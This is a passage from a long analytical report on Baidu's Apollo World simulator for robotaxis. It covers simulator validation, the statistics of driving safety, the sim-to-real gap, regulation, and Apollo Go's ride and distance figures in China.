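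Wayve has gone a little further. According to James, Wayve says that early studies found simulated tests closely mirrored real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the share of synthetic tests it rejects to a fifth of the earlier level. That could be a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, and it measures how many generated tests are usable, not how well the usable ones predict what happens on a road. More promisingly, Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project that aims to validate such models for safety evaluation.

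Pony.ai says that when a car makes a poor decision, PonyWorld 2.0 compares what the driving software planned with what happened. The software may have chosen the right action but executed it badly, chosen the wrong action, or learned the wrong response because simulated traffic behaved differently from real traffic. In the last case, engineers know the simulator needs correcting, and the system can prompt them to collect recordings of, for example, a junction in low evening sun. Pony.ai hasn't published how often simulator errors cause poor decisions, which would be a good measure of PonyWorld's accuracy.

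The lack of an agreed standard also affects regulators. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge world models in safety-critical use.

### How researchers build and score such systems

Academic papers show more clearly how these simulators work. *DriveArena*, a 2025 paper from the computer-vision conference ICCV, describes a platform with two parts. A traffic simulator moves all the vehicles over a street map, and a generative model draws what the test car's cameras would see in every direction. The driving software plans a path from those images, the traffic simulator updates every vehicle's position, and the generative model draws the next set of images.

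The division makes mistakes easier to trace. If a car ahead vanishes from the images but remains in the traffic simulator, the image generator caused the error. The division also means that the traffic can be more or less realistic than the images, so engineers have to test both.

DriveArena was built partly because recorded test sets can overstate how well driving software performs. Many recordings show a car going straight ahead, so software can score well on them by continuing its current motion. In a closed-loop simulation, small steering errors add up, and the software has to drive on from wherever they leave the car.

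To score a drive, they use a measure called the PDM score and multiply it by the share of the route that the car completes:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Driving score = route completion × PDM score

Each term runs from 0 to 1. NC covers at-fault collisions, DAC covers whether the car stays on the drivable road, EP measures progress, TTC covers whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. A car that has no collisions, stays on the road and scores 0.8 for EP, 0.9 for TTC and 1 for C gets a PDM score of 0.875. If it gets stuck after a fifth of the route, its driving score falls to 0.175. If it causes a collision, NC is 0, so both scores are 0 whatever the other terms are.

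WeRide scores similar qualities in GENESIS, including safety, comfort and travel efficiency, but it hasn't published a formula. Baidu could report a driving score for Apollo Go's software on complete virtual trips, but that would still rate the software and not the simulator. To rate the images, researchers often calculate a Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated pictures. The distance is zero when the statistics match, but a low distance doesn't show that a simulated van brakes at the right moment.

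*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), by researchers at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, goes further and trains driving software inside the simulator. Software trained only to copy recordings of good drivers gets few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, so it may not learn how to steer back. In a simulator, it can make that error and practise correcting it. The researchers tried two kinds of simulation. One shifts recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position, and the other uses a learned world model. Both produced software that could drive without hand-written rules.

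They then tested the software in closed-loop simulation and in a real driver-assistance system. The road test can expose errors that the simulator and the software might share, but it is an easier standard than Apollo Go's because a driver-assistance system has a person ready to take over.

### Elephants and complete trips

Chinese commentary on the launch sharply contrasted Baidu with Waymo. According to the subtitle of the DoNews column, Waymo is still simulating elephants while Baidu has already completed a whole taxi order in a virtual city. The column itself is more careful, acknowledging that Waymo's model generates both camera and lidar data and that Waymo has a large driverless fleet to learn from.

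The contrast reflects the companies' choice of demonstrations more than any proven difference in ability. Waymo showed an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, but it also showed a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, which a robotaxi is much more likely to meet. It says the model can generate everyday driving too, and its longer examples include a busy neighbourhood, a steep street with motorcyclists and an SUV making a U-turn. Rare events were a natural choice for Waymo's launch because they show what Genie 3's broad training adds.

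Baidu runs a taxi service and wants to enter more cities, so it had reason to show a virtual passenger's complete trip, which makes the system's purpose obvious. Accepting an order and dropping someone off also sound like extra abilities, although keeping the streets and other road users consistent in between is technically harder.

Apollo World may differ from Waymo's simulator in the length of the trips it can simulate. Baidu says its virtual cars can drive between any two points in the city, while Waymo has described longer scenes without claiming a whole ride. If Apollo World can run for 20 minutes without cars disappearing or streets changing shape, it may well be ahead here. To confirm this, both companies would need to publish how often such errors occur over a complete trip. On the other hand, Baidu would still have to show that Apollo World can handle objects missing from its recordings.

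### Was Apollo World the first of its kind?

DoNews calls Apollo World the first agent-driven, all-sensor world model for physical AI (AI that controls machines such as cars and robots). 可杨 and 金融界's *百度Apollo首次披露Apollo World世界模型，已在萝卜快跑测试中投入使用* (2026) reports only that Baidu was disclosing its model for the first time, which leaves open whether a competitor already had something similar. DoNews's claim may have come from Baidu's publicity or from a loose reading of that wording.

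The stronger version is wrong if taken broadly. By January 2026, more than nine months before Baidu's event, WeRide's GENESIS had modelled road users as agents and generated lidar data. WeRide also used the term "physical AI" in its announcement. It called GENESIS a simulation model at the time, but by June WeRide (2026) was calling it a world model, still well ahead of Baidu.

Other systems had parts of this combination earlier. Waymo's simulator produced camera and lidar output in February 2026. DriveArena had closed-loop control of every vehicle in 2025 but produced only camera images. Its researchers also call it the first platform to combine varied traffic, all-round images and that degree of control, and Wayve (2023) called GAIA-1 the first generative world model designed specifically for autonomous driving.

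机器之心 describes Apollo World as modelling the robotaxi and nearby road users jointly and generating both kinds of sensor data, whereas WeRide describes GENESIS as four separate modules. Baidu may have been the first to put all of this into one learned model and run complete taxi trips in it, but neither company has published enough about its design for outsiders to tell.

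## Can simulated kilometres show that a robotaxi is safe?

It takes a lot of driving to show that a robotaxi is safe, because fatal crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven, or about 6.8 per billion kilometres. A test fleet could drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet must drive to rule that out.

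### The distance needed

Suppose a fleet's true rate is R deaths per kilometre, and every kilometre carries the same risk. The chance of driving n kilometres without a death is then (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Rn) when R is tiny. To rule out a rate of R with confidence C, the fleet has to drive so far that, at that rate, it would have only a 1 − C chance of getting there without a death:

e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

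n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At the usual 95% confidence level, the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths without a death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At the death rate of human drivers in the United States, that distance is 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

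That is the best case, since any death would lengthen the test. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles (14 billion kilometres), by which point about 96 people would have died. The same 100 cars would need roughly 400 years to drive that far.

Apollo Go is far larger than the fleets of 2016 and has driven more than 240 million kilometres without a safety driver. The same formula, R = 3/n, gives the highest death rate that is still plausible after n kilometres without a death. Even if nobody had died in those 240 million kilometres, the 95% upper limit would be about 12.5 deaths per billion kilometres, nearly twice the American rate. A fleet as dangerous as American drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a death.

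The American figure is only a rough benchmark because it covers every kind of vehicle on every kind of road, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile was about 20 times the overall rate. A better comparison would be with people driving cars on the same Chinese streets at the same times of day. If those drivers are safer than the American average, Apollo Go would have to drive even further to show that it is as safe as they are.

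Injuries are common enough to measure. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about six million injury-free kilometres could rule out a rate that high for a robotaxi fleet. Apollo Go's cars drive that far in under three weeks. The test takes longer if the fleet injures people, but it is still feasible for a service of this size.

A further problem is that the software keeps changing. Apollo Go's 240 million kilometres span many versions, and Baidu's new end-to-end system has driven only a little over a million kilometres without a safety driver. A million kilometres without a death would rule out only death rates above 3,000 per billion kilometres, more than 400 times the American rate.

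The road test for each new version, which averages more than 700,000 kilometres, is also short by this standard. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one crash over that distance. Software that crashed twice as often would still have about a one-in-five chance of finishing without a crash. Baidu also looks for dangerous situations, which makes its test more sensitive. How much more depends on Baidu's definition of dangerous, which press accounts of the Shenzhen event don't give.

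### Baidu's simulation figures

At its claimed maximum of 100,000 kilometres a day, Apollo World could match those 700,000 kilometres in a week. A hundred real test cars would take about 11 weeks if each drove 91 kilometres a day, the rate implied by the comparison with three years of real driving. The time saved matters because Baidu has to test every version again. Engineers can also try dangerous manoeuvres in simulation without putting anyone at risk.

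But a test car that ran 16 hours a day at 30 km/h would cover 480 kilometres a day and match one day of simulation in about seven months. Sia attributes the three-year comparison to Baidu, while 东方财富网 attributes it to industry analysts.

Apollo World also produces less driving than Apollo Go's real cars, which covered about 370,000 kilometres a day in the third quarter of 2026. Even at full capacity, the simulator would need about 12 years to reach 440 million kilometres, and Baidu would replace the software many times before then. The real cars mostly run software Baidu already released, so their distance can't replace tests of the next version. But if Apollo World only reproduced average traffic, it would add little to what Baidu learns about rare dangers on the road, so most of the benefit has to come from choosing which kilometres to simulate.

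### Choosing hard scenarios

Most driving is uneventful, so engineers can learn more by simulating the few situations in which a crash is likely. They can then correct for having made those situations more common than they really are. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In its simplest form:

crash rate = (simulated crashes / simulated kilometres) × (p / q)

Here p is the share of real kilometres that contain the hard situation, and q is its share of simulated kilometres.

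Suppose a new version of the software crashes in one out of every 1,000 difficult merges and never crashes otherwise. If one real kilometre in 10,000 contains such a merge, the software will crash once every 10 million kilometres. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would have to simulate 100 million kilometres to produce ten crashes, which would take Apollo World 1,000 days.

Now suppose the engineers simulate only difficult merges, so q is 1. They can expect ten crashes in 10,000 kilometres, which Apollo World could simulate in less than two and a half hours. The formula gives the correct rate of (10 / 10,000) × (1 / 10,000), or one crash per 10 million kilometres.

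The method depends on p, which engineers have to learn from real roads. It also depends on their having included every important danger, and on simulated drivers behaving like real ones. If any of these is wrong, the simulation still produces ten crashes and the same estimate:

| What happens on real roads | Estimated crashes per 10 million km | Actual crashes per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1 | 1 |
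| Difficult merges are five times as common | 1 | 5 |
| A danger missing from the simulator causes one crash every 5 million km | 1 | 3 |
| Merges are four times as likely to end in a crash because real drivers give way less often | 1 | 4 |

The error in the second row is most likely in a new city, where Baidu has few recordings and would most like to replace road tests with simulation. If engineers applied the frequency of merges in Wuhan to Hong Kong, the estimate could be very wrong even if the simulator modelled each merge accurately.

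Engineers don't need to know p to find faults, however. If the virtual car hits a cyclist who swerves round a parked van, they can correct the software without knowing how often cyclists do that. Baidu's account of Apollo World mostly describes this kind of work. According to Sia, the system turns high-risk encounters from real driving into repeatable tests and generates situations that Apollo Go's cars have not yet met. Such tests can make the software safer, but the number of hard scenes it passes doesn't show how often the cars would crash on real roads.

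### The sim-to-real gap

The last two rows of the table are examples of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a driving system performs in simulation and on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. A simulator can create false alarms, so that engineers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulation. A simulator that is easier than the road hides faults and creates false confidence, which is more dangerous to passengers.

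Some errors come from the simulated sensors. Raindrops and spray scatter real lidar pulses, for instance. If Apollo World produced cleaner lidar data in heavy rain than a real sensor does, the software might detect a cyclist at 60 metres in simulation but only at 40 metres on the road. At 50 km/h, the robotaxi would have 1.4 seconds less to react than in simulation.

Errors in the physics can be just as serious. Real brakes take a moment to build up force. If the simulated brakes responded a fifth of a second sooner, a car braking from 50 km/h would stop nearly three metres shorter in simulation than on the road. A collision with a pedestrian could then appear as a near miss.

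Other drivers are probably harder to simulate than brakes or rain, because no formula describes how people drive. Suppose nine out of ten simulated drivers let the robotaxi merge, but only six out of ten real drivers do. Software that assumes drivers will give way would be wrong four times as often on the road as in the simulator.

The training data can make this worse. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) reports that world models trained only on recordings of expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behaviour. Apollo Go's recordings probably have a similar bias, because its cars are built to drive cautiously. Baidu most needs Apollo World's predictions to be right when a faulty version of the software does something dangerous, such as swerving towards a van, but such moves are rare in its training data.

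Baidu also develops both the simulator and the driving software, so the two may miss the same hazards. Suppose that, out of 1,000 kinds of hazard, the software mishandles ten and the simulator leaves out 100. If the two sets were unrelated, the simulator would fail to reveal about one of the ten faults. But if engineers trained both systems on the same recordings, the simulator would often leave out the hazards that the software mishandles, and it might reveal none of the ten faults. Test scenes from crash reports, a regulator or another company would reduce this risk, because they wouldn't depend on what Apollo Go's cars recorded.

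### How well do simulated and real tests agree?

Researchers have studied parts of this question much more than the whole. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap, selected from 4,195 publications. About 76% tried to reduce the gap, and 94% included some way to measure it or check the result. But only 61 studies, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images make a test more likely to catch a dangerous fault.

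The review also cites evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that failures found in simulation may recur only partly on a physical vehicle. Whether a robotaxi passes a test in Apollo World could therefore depend partly on the simulator.

Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four kinds of test directly. The experiment used a small-scale car with a real camera and lidar, a virtual copy of the car, and two driving systems, one modular and one end-to-end. Both systems drove indoor courses with obstacles in each of four settings:

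- software-in-the-loop, where the driving software runs in a simulated environment
- vehicle-in-the-loop, where a physical car interacts with a partly or fully virtual environment
- mixed reality, which adds virtual elements to a physical test
- a fully real test.

The first two simplified important aspects of real movement and sensing. Mixed reality made the sensor data more realistic without making the driving less safe or harder to control. Baidu describes Apollo World as a software-in-the-loop system, so the result suggests that Baidu should also test with a physical car. But the result is weak evidence about full-size robotaxis, because a small car indoors doesn't face wet roads or impatient lorry drivers.

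A short road test may also be unable to confirm even a large improvement measured in simulation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Era of Post-Training for Autonomous Driving*, reported that further training cut the collision rate by 45.5% in closed-loop simulation. They also tested the system over about 200 kilometres on real roads with no disengagements, which are moments when a person has to take over. By the formula above, that result rules out only rates higher than one disengagement every 67 kilometres. The drive shows that the system works on a real road, but it can't confirm a 45.5% fall in collisions.

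People who build and test these systems have similar doubts. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 50.68% of follow-up responses said simulators may not fully capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise, and 29.73% of participants pointed to a lack of dynamic simulation. Apollo World's reactive traffic addresses the lack of dynamic simulation, but not the concern about how well simulators capture real conditions.

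Even a high agreement figure can be misleading, because it leaves out the most important number, the share of track failures that the simulator misses. Suppose engineers run 200 scenes both in a simulator and on a test track. The car passes both versions of 150 scenes and fails both versions of 30. It fails another 15 only in the simulator and 5 only on the track. The two tests agree on 90% of the scenes, but the simulator missed 5 of the 35 track failures, or one in seven.

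### Baidu's reply

Sia reports that Baidu responds to these doubts by saying that real driving and virtual tests continually improve each other. DoNews adds that road data covers only what has already happened, and presents Apollo World as a way to prepare for dangers that Apollo Go's cars have not yet encountered.

This is a sensible way to develop a simulator, and few companies have as much driverless data as Baidu. But a steady supply of data doesn't show that the simulator's errors are shrinking, and Baidu has not published the comparisons with real traffic that could show it.

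Road data will also correct some of the simulator's errors much faster than others. Apollo Go's cars encounter thousands of ordinary merges every day, so Baidu should quickly notice if its simulated drivers merge too timidly. But the cars might encounter a driver falling asleep at the wheel only once in several years. Baidu therefore has little evidence for checking how it simulates the rarest dangers, and the same shortage makes road testing slow.

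Baidu could support its case by publishing Apollo World's forecasts before it releases a new version, then publishing the real rates. The forecasts would cover how often the car will brake hard, meet a driver who cuts in, or request remote assistance in each city. If the car braked hard once every 500 kilometres, a million kilometres would give about 2,000 cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 4%. Apollo Go's fleet drives that far in three days. Poor forecasts would be a strong reason to distrust Apollo World, though accurate forecasts of everyday events wouldn't prove that it is right about fatal crashes. Baidu could also run more dangerous scenes both in the simulator and on a closed track with dummies, and publish how many failures the simulator missed.

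Baidu and a research centre of China's Ministry of Public Security have already helped to write a voluntary standard that describes much of the necessary evidence, the China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025). Under the standard, testers assess a simulator's credibility before they begin, run each case at least three times, and don't change the simulator or the driving software during the tests.

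An advisory annex explains how to assess a simulator's credibility. Developers compare real and simulated data on measures such as the detection rate, the car's speed or when it starts to brake. The match has to meet a threshold, which the annex doesn't specify. Developers also estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin for it. They check the simulator on different scenes from those in the driving test, so that tuning it to the test scenes doesn't make it look better than it is. Baidu hasn't said whether Apollo World has gone through such an assessment.

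### What regulators ask for

Regulators in China and Europe accept simulation, alongside physical tests, as part of the evidence that a driving system is safe. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Independent testing organisations will then run confirmatory tests of all three kinds, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Baidu would therefore still need road tests even if its simulator were very accurate.

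The standard also requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. That is a higher bar than the American average above, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. A manufacturer could hardly prove from road data before launch that its system meets this bar for deaths, so assessors will have to rely partly on simulation and on their judgement of how the company manages safety.

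Chinese specialists are still working out how to judge the simulators. *Simulation Credibility Assessment System for Type Approval of Autonomous Driving Products* (Zhang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing so during type approval, the official check before a vehicle model goes on sale. On 10 November, a national standards committee published draft guidance on testing end-to-end driving systems, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The guidance would be particularly relevant to Baidu's new software, but it is not binding and is open for comment until 10 December.

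The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted a separate rule, Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

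Under the regulation, manufacturers will have to show that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management, and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives companies some freedom in how they use simulation but makes the result depend heavily on how well assessors understand the simulator.

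Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main passages on simulated tests. Companies have to explain how they chose their scenarios and set targets for covering the conditions in which the car will drive. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of those conditions. Foretellix, which sells software for this work, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but the passages it quotes don't rule out distance as part of the evidence. A total such as 100,000 kilometres a day would clearly not be enough on its own, because it doesn't show which situations were tested.

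The forum has also drawn up a companion global regulation, and China's standard builds on its draft. An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation tool. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for guidance on Regulation No. 185, would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests stay within what the tool can do. Apollo World's documentation might have to state how long a trip can run before errors build up, or whether the system simulates grip on snow.

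Baidu's plan to keep improving Apollo World could complicate approval. The EU's general vehicle-approval law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), requires a physical test to show that a mathematical model gives comparable results. If a later change to the model is likely to invalidate that comparison, the authority can require a new comparison. Retraining a learned world model may change all of it, so an update that simulates cyclists more realistically could simulate lorry drivers less realistically. Baidu would probably have to freeze a version for official tests and check each replacement against real driving.

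Regulators have not settled how accurate a simulator must be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a recent UN workshop on replacing physical vehicle tests with virtual ones left issues unresolved, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

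## How large are the driverless services in China?

By October 2026, Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had passed 390 million in total by 31 October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). An autonomous kilometre is one driven by the software, with or without a safety driver in the car. These totals don't show how many passengers the service carries, and Baidu has published less about ridership in 2026 than in 2025.

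Reports of the Apollo World launch on 3 November gave lower totals of 28 cities and 350 million kilometres, which Baidu (2026) had published on 18 August in its second-quarter results. These were the latest totals that journalists in Shenzhen had, because the third-quarter results did not come out until 16 November.

### From Changsha to Wuhan

Baidu started Apollo in 2017 as an open software platform for other developers. In 2020 it opened robotaxi rides to the public in Changsha, a city in central China, with safety drivers in the cars. Baidu launched the service's Chinese brand, 萝卜快跑, in August 2021, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that paid rides without a safety driver began in Wuhan in August 2022, and that Baidu received permission for them in Shenzhen's Pingshan district in June 2023.

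Lucia describes the mainland operations as 100% fully driverless. Baidu had already said so in November 2025, when it named Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan and four other cities among those it served. The percentage doesn't measure how much of each city the passenger service covers, so Baidu could count a city as 100% driverless with only ten driverless cars in one suburb.

Wuhan was Apollo Go's largest city in China, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), and the service area there covered about 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a number of the cars stopped in traffic, and Apollo Go suspended rides across the city the next day. By 3 August, people could again call cars in three districts, 凤凰网 reported. 金融科技日报 found that users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, but in Caidian district the app took orders and people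 waited a long time without getting a car.

It isn't clear what has happened since. In November, 虎嗅网 reported that local authorities had told a resident that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial trials. That fits poorly with a restart in August. The August rides may have been part of a limited trial, or Baidu may have cut the service back again. The service may well be unavailable for now to commuters like the woman in the earlier example, who takes a robotaxi home from work in Wuhan.

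### Rides and cities, quarter by quarter

Baidu's results give a ride count for most of 2025 and the start of 2026:

| Quarter | Fully driverless rides | Growth on a year earlier | Cities when results came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | About 1.3 million (estimate) | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | Over 2.2 million | 148% | 16 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 million | 212% | 22 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.4 million | Over 200% (all rides) | 26 |
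| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | Over 120% (all rides) | 27 |
| Q2 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 28 |
| Q3 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 30 |

The top row is an estimate, made by subtracting the other three quarters' total of about 8.7 million driverless rides from the more than 10 million that AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings* gives for all of 2025. Baidu published the ride count for the second quarter of 2025, and the number of cities comes from Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). China Daily reported the third-quarter figures. The next two rows come from Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) and its first-quarter results (2026).

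Rides rose by about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, 40% in the third and 10% in the fourth, each compared with the previous quarter. They then fell by about 6% in the first quarter of 2026. The Wuhan suspension can't have caused the slowdown or the fall, because it began on the first day of the second quarter of 2026. Year-on-year growth rates make the slowdown harder to see because they compare each quarter with one a year earlier, when the service was much smaller.

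The weekly figures look better. Apollo Go averaged more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, according to Stock News' *Baidu Group-SW (09888) Reports Q3 Total Revenue of RMB31.2 Billion* (2025). Baidu then reported weekly peaks of over 300,000 in the fourth quarter and over 350,000 in March 2026. But the 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026 come to only about 250,000 a week, so some weeks must have been much quieter than the March peak. The Lunar New Year holiday in February may partly explain this. The service may therefore have started growing again just before the cars stopped in Wuhan.

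Baidu's second-quarter release contains no ride count, weekly peak or growth rate, so the pace of rides can only be estimated from cumulative totals. Baidu reported more than 22 million rides as of April, and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a total of over 23 million on 18 August. Both totals are rounded down, so the increase could be anything up to two million. At the first-quarter pace, the service would have provided nearly four million rides between the end of April and 18 August. Its actual pace was therefore about half that at best.

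The loss of Wuhan probably explains much of the drop. Baidu also had little chance to make up for it elsewhere. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July.

Over the same period the number of cities rose from 27 to 28, and later to 30, which makes it a poor measure of the service's size. 虎嗅网 compares the expansion to a funnel, in which a company first gets permission to test in a city, then carries passengers, then charges for driverless rides, and finally earns enough per car to cover the direct costs of running it. Baidu's 30 cities include places at every stage, such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing, and Dubai, where it sells driverless rides. About 20 of the cities are in China, according to 金融科技日报.

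Baidu may start to focus less on the number of cities it serves. On the third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Robin Li said the company would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and commercial potential, and make fuller use of its cars.

### Autonomous and fully driverless kilometres

Baidu's distance totals cover a longer period than its ride counts, but they require some care to interpret. The last column below is the total autonomous distance minus the fully driverless distance.

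| Results published | Autonomous km | Fully driverless km | With a safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 240 million | 140 million | 100 million |
| 26 February 2026 | 300 million | 190 million | 110 million |
| 18 May 2026 | 330 million | 220 million | 110 million |
| 18 August 2026 | 350 million | 240 million | 110 million |
| 16 November 2026 (up to 31 October) | 390 million | Not reported | Unknown |

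Most of these figures are reported as "over" a round number, so the real totals may be up to ten million higher. Even so, the last column barely changes after February. Nearly all the distance Apollo Go added between February and August was driverless, and most of the driving with a safety driver took place in 2025 or earlier.

If the difference between the autonomous and driverless totals had stayed at 110 million kilometres, the driverless total would have reached about 280 million by the end of October. 杨's account of the third-quarter results doesn't give the actual figure. This omission matters more than it would have a year ago because Apollo Go is now testing on open roads in London and Switzerland, and kilometres driven with a safety driver add only to the autonomous total.

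The distance driven each day slumped along with the rides. Cars drove roughly 500,000 driverless kilometres a day between November and February, 370,000 from then to mid-May, and 220,000 from then to mid-August. The distance then seems to have recovered. Even allowing for rounding, the cars averaged more than 400,000 autonomous kilometres a day from 18 August to 31 October, compared with at most 330,000 in the previous three months.

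The third-quarter average of about 370,000 kilometres a day includes July and early August, when the cars were driving less, so the daily distance in October was probably higher. Robotaxis also drive without passengers, on the way to a pick-up or while waiting for an order, so more driving doesn't necessarily mean more passengers.

The software that Baidu is now promoting accounts for only a small part of the company's driverless kilometres. 金融界 describes Apollo Go as a platform that runs end-to-end technology at scale, but the end-to-end system had driven "more than a million" driverless kilometres, about 0.4% of the 240 million that Baidu had reported by then. Even if "more than a million" means nine million, the share is below 4%.

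The rest of the record is still good evidence that Baidu can run a driverless taxi service, including dispatching, charging and repairs. It also shows what the older driving system could do. But as Baidu moves its cars to the new system, the total will keep rising, and a growing share of it will reflect software the cars no longer use.

### The jump in Shenzhen

Baidu reported that driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in the third quarter of 2026 from the quarter before. It had already been allowed to charge for driverless rides in Shenzhen's Pingshan district for three years. 虎嗅网 reports that Baidu enlarged the service area, added pick-up points and improved how the fleet runs.

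Outsiders can't tell how much of the 170% growth in Baidu's Shenzhen orders came from busier cars and how much from a larger fleet, because Baidu hasn't published its fleet size, rides per car or revenue there. If 100 cars had provided 1,000 rides a day in the second quarter, the increase to 2,700 could have come from the same cars each providing 27 rides instead of ten, which would be a large gain in efficiency. It could also have come from 270 cars that were no busier than before. Baidu also didn't give the number of orders it started from, and a small service can easily grow by 170%.

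Some of the new orders may also come from people trying a robotaxi once or using a discount. 虎嗅网 argues that the long-run test is whether passengers come back when the discounts shrink. Figures for the next two or three quarters would help show this, if Baidu publishes them.

### How many robotaxis are there?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that also tracks electric vehicles, estimated that the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in about 20 cities. Lucia, who cites the estimate, says commercial services are concentrated in China and the United States but doesn't give a figure for each. Baidu alone claimed 22 cities by October 2025, so the IEA must count cities more strictly than Baidu.

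Baidu doesn't publish the size of Apollo Go's fleet, but its ride figures allow a rough estimate. In the best week of March 2026, the service provided about 50,000 rides a day. 金融科技日报 gives a peak of 20 rides a day per car in Wuhan. At that rate, Apollo Go would have needed 2,500 cars, and at 15 rides a day, about 3,300. A fleet in the low thousands therefore seems likely, which would be a sizeable share of the world's robotaxis.

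Morgan Stanley, an American bank, has estimated that China's fleet could reach one million by 2035, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). That is 125 times the IEA's count for the whole world. To reach that size, the Chinese fleet would have to grow by more than 60% a year for ten years. The global fleet grew faster than that in 2025, but from a very small base. The months after the Wuhan failure also showed that a single incident can delay a large part of the industry.

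### Apollo Go's rivals

In November 2025, Baidu said that Apollo Go's order volume in China was 15 times that of its closest competitor, according to iTiger's *Baidu Q3 Earnings Call*. Apollo Go provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter, so the competitor would have provided about 2,250 a day. Baidu's comparison is now a year old, and Apollo Go has since gone months without most or all of its Wuhan business, so its lead has probably narrowed.

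Pony.ai is the easiest rival to compare with Apollo Go, because it publishes figures per car. Its newest robotaxis in Shenzhen each averaged 23 rides a day in February 2026, according to 虎嗅网, slightly more than Apollo Go's reported peak in Wuhan. At that rate, the competitor in Baidu's comparison would have needed only about 100 cars. In November Pony.ai added its driverless bZ4X service with Toyota in one district of Guangzhou, but the number of cars there is not public.

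WeRide runs robotaxis in Guangzhou too, but it also sells vehicles and licenses its technology. Lucia reports that WeRide has positive unit economics in Guangzhou, meaning a car there brings in more than it costs to run. That would be very difficult if WeRide had to pay safety drivers, so at least part of the Guangzhou fleet probably runs without them.

XPENG's YOYO is much smaller. Wu (2026) reports in *XPENG names robotaxi service XPENG YOYO, moves toward public trials* that the first production robotaxi, based on XPENG's GX model, left the factory in May 2026. In July the company ran through the whole process from booking to drop-off and began rides for employees. By August it had completed more than 2,000 internal test rides and had approval to test without a safety driver on designated roads. Apollo Go averaged 2,000 rides in less than an hour and a half in the first quarter.

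YOYO is still open only to invited users. XPENG has charged for some rides, but only in limited trials meant to test the whole service, including payment.

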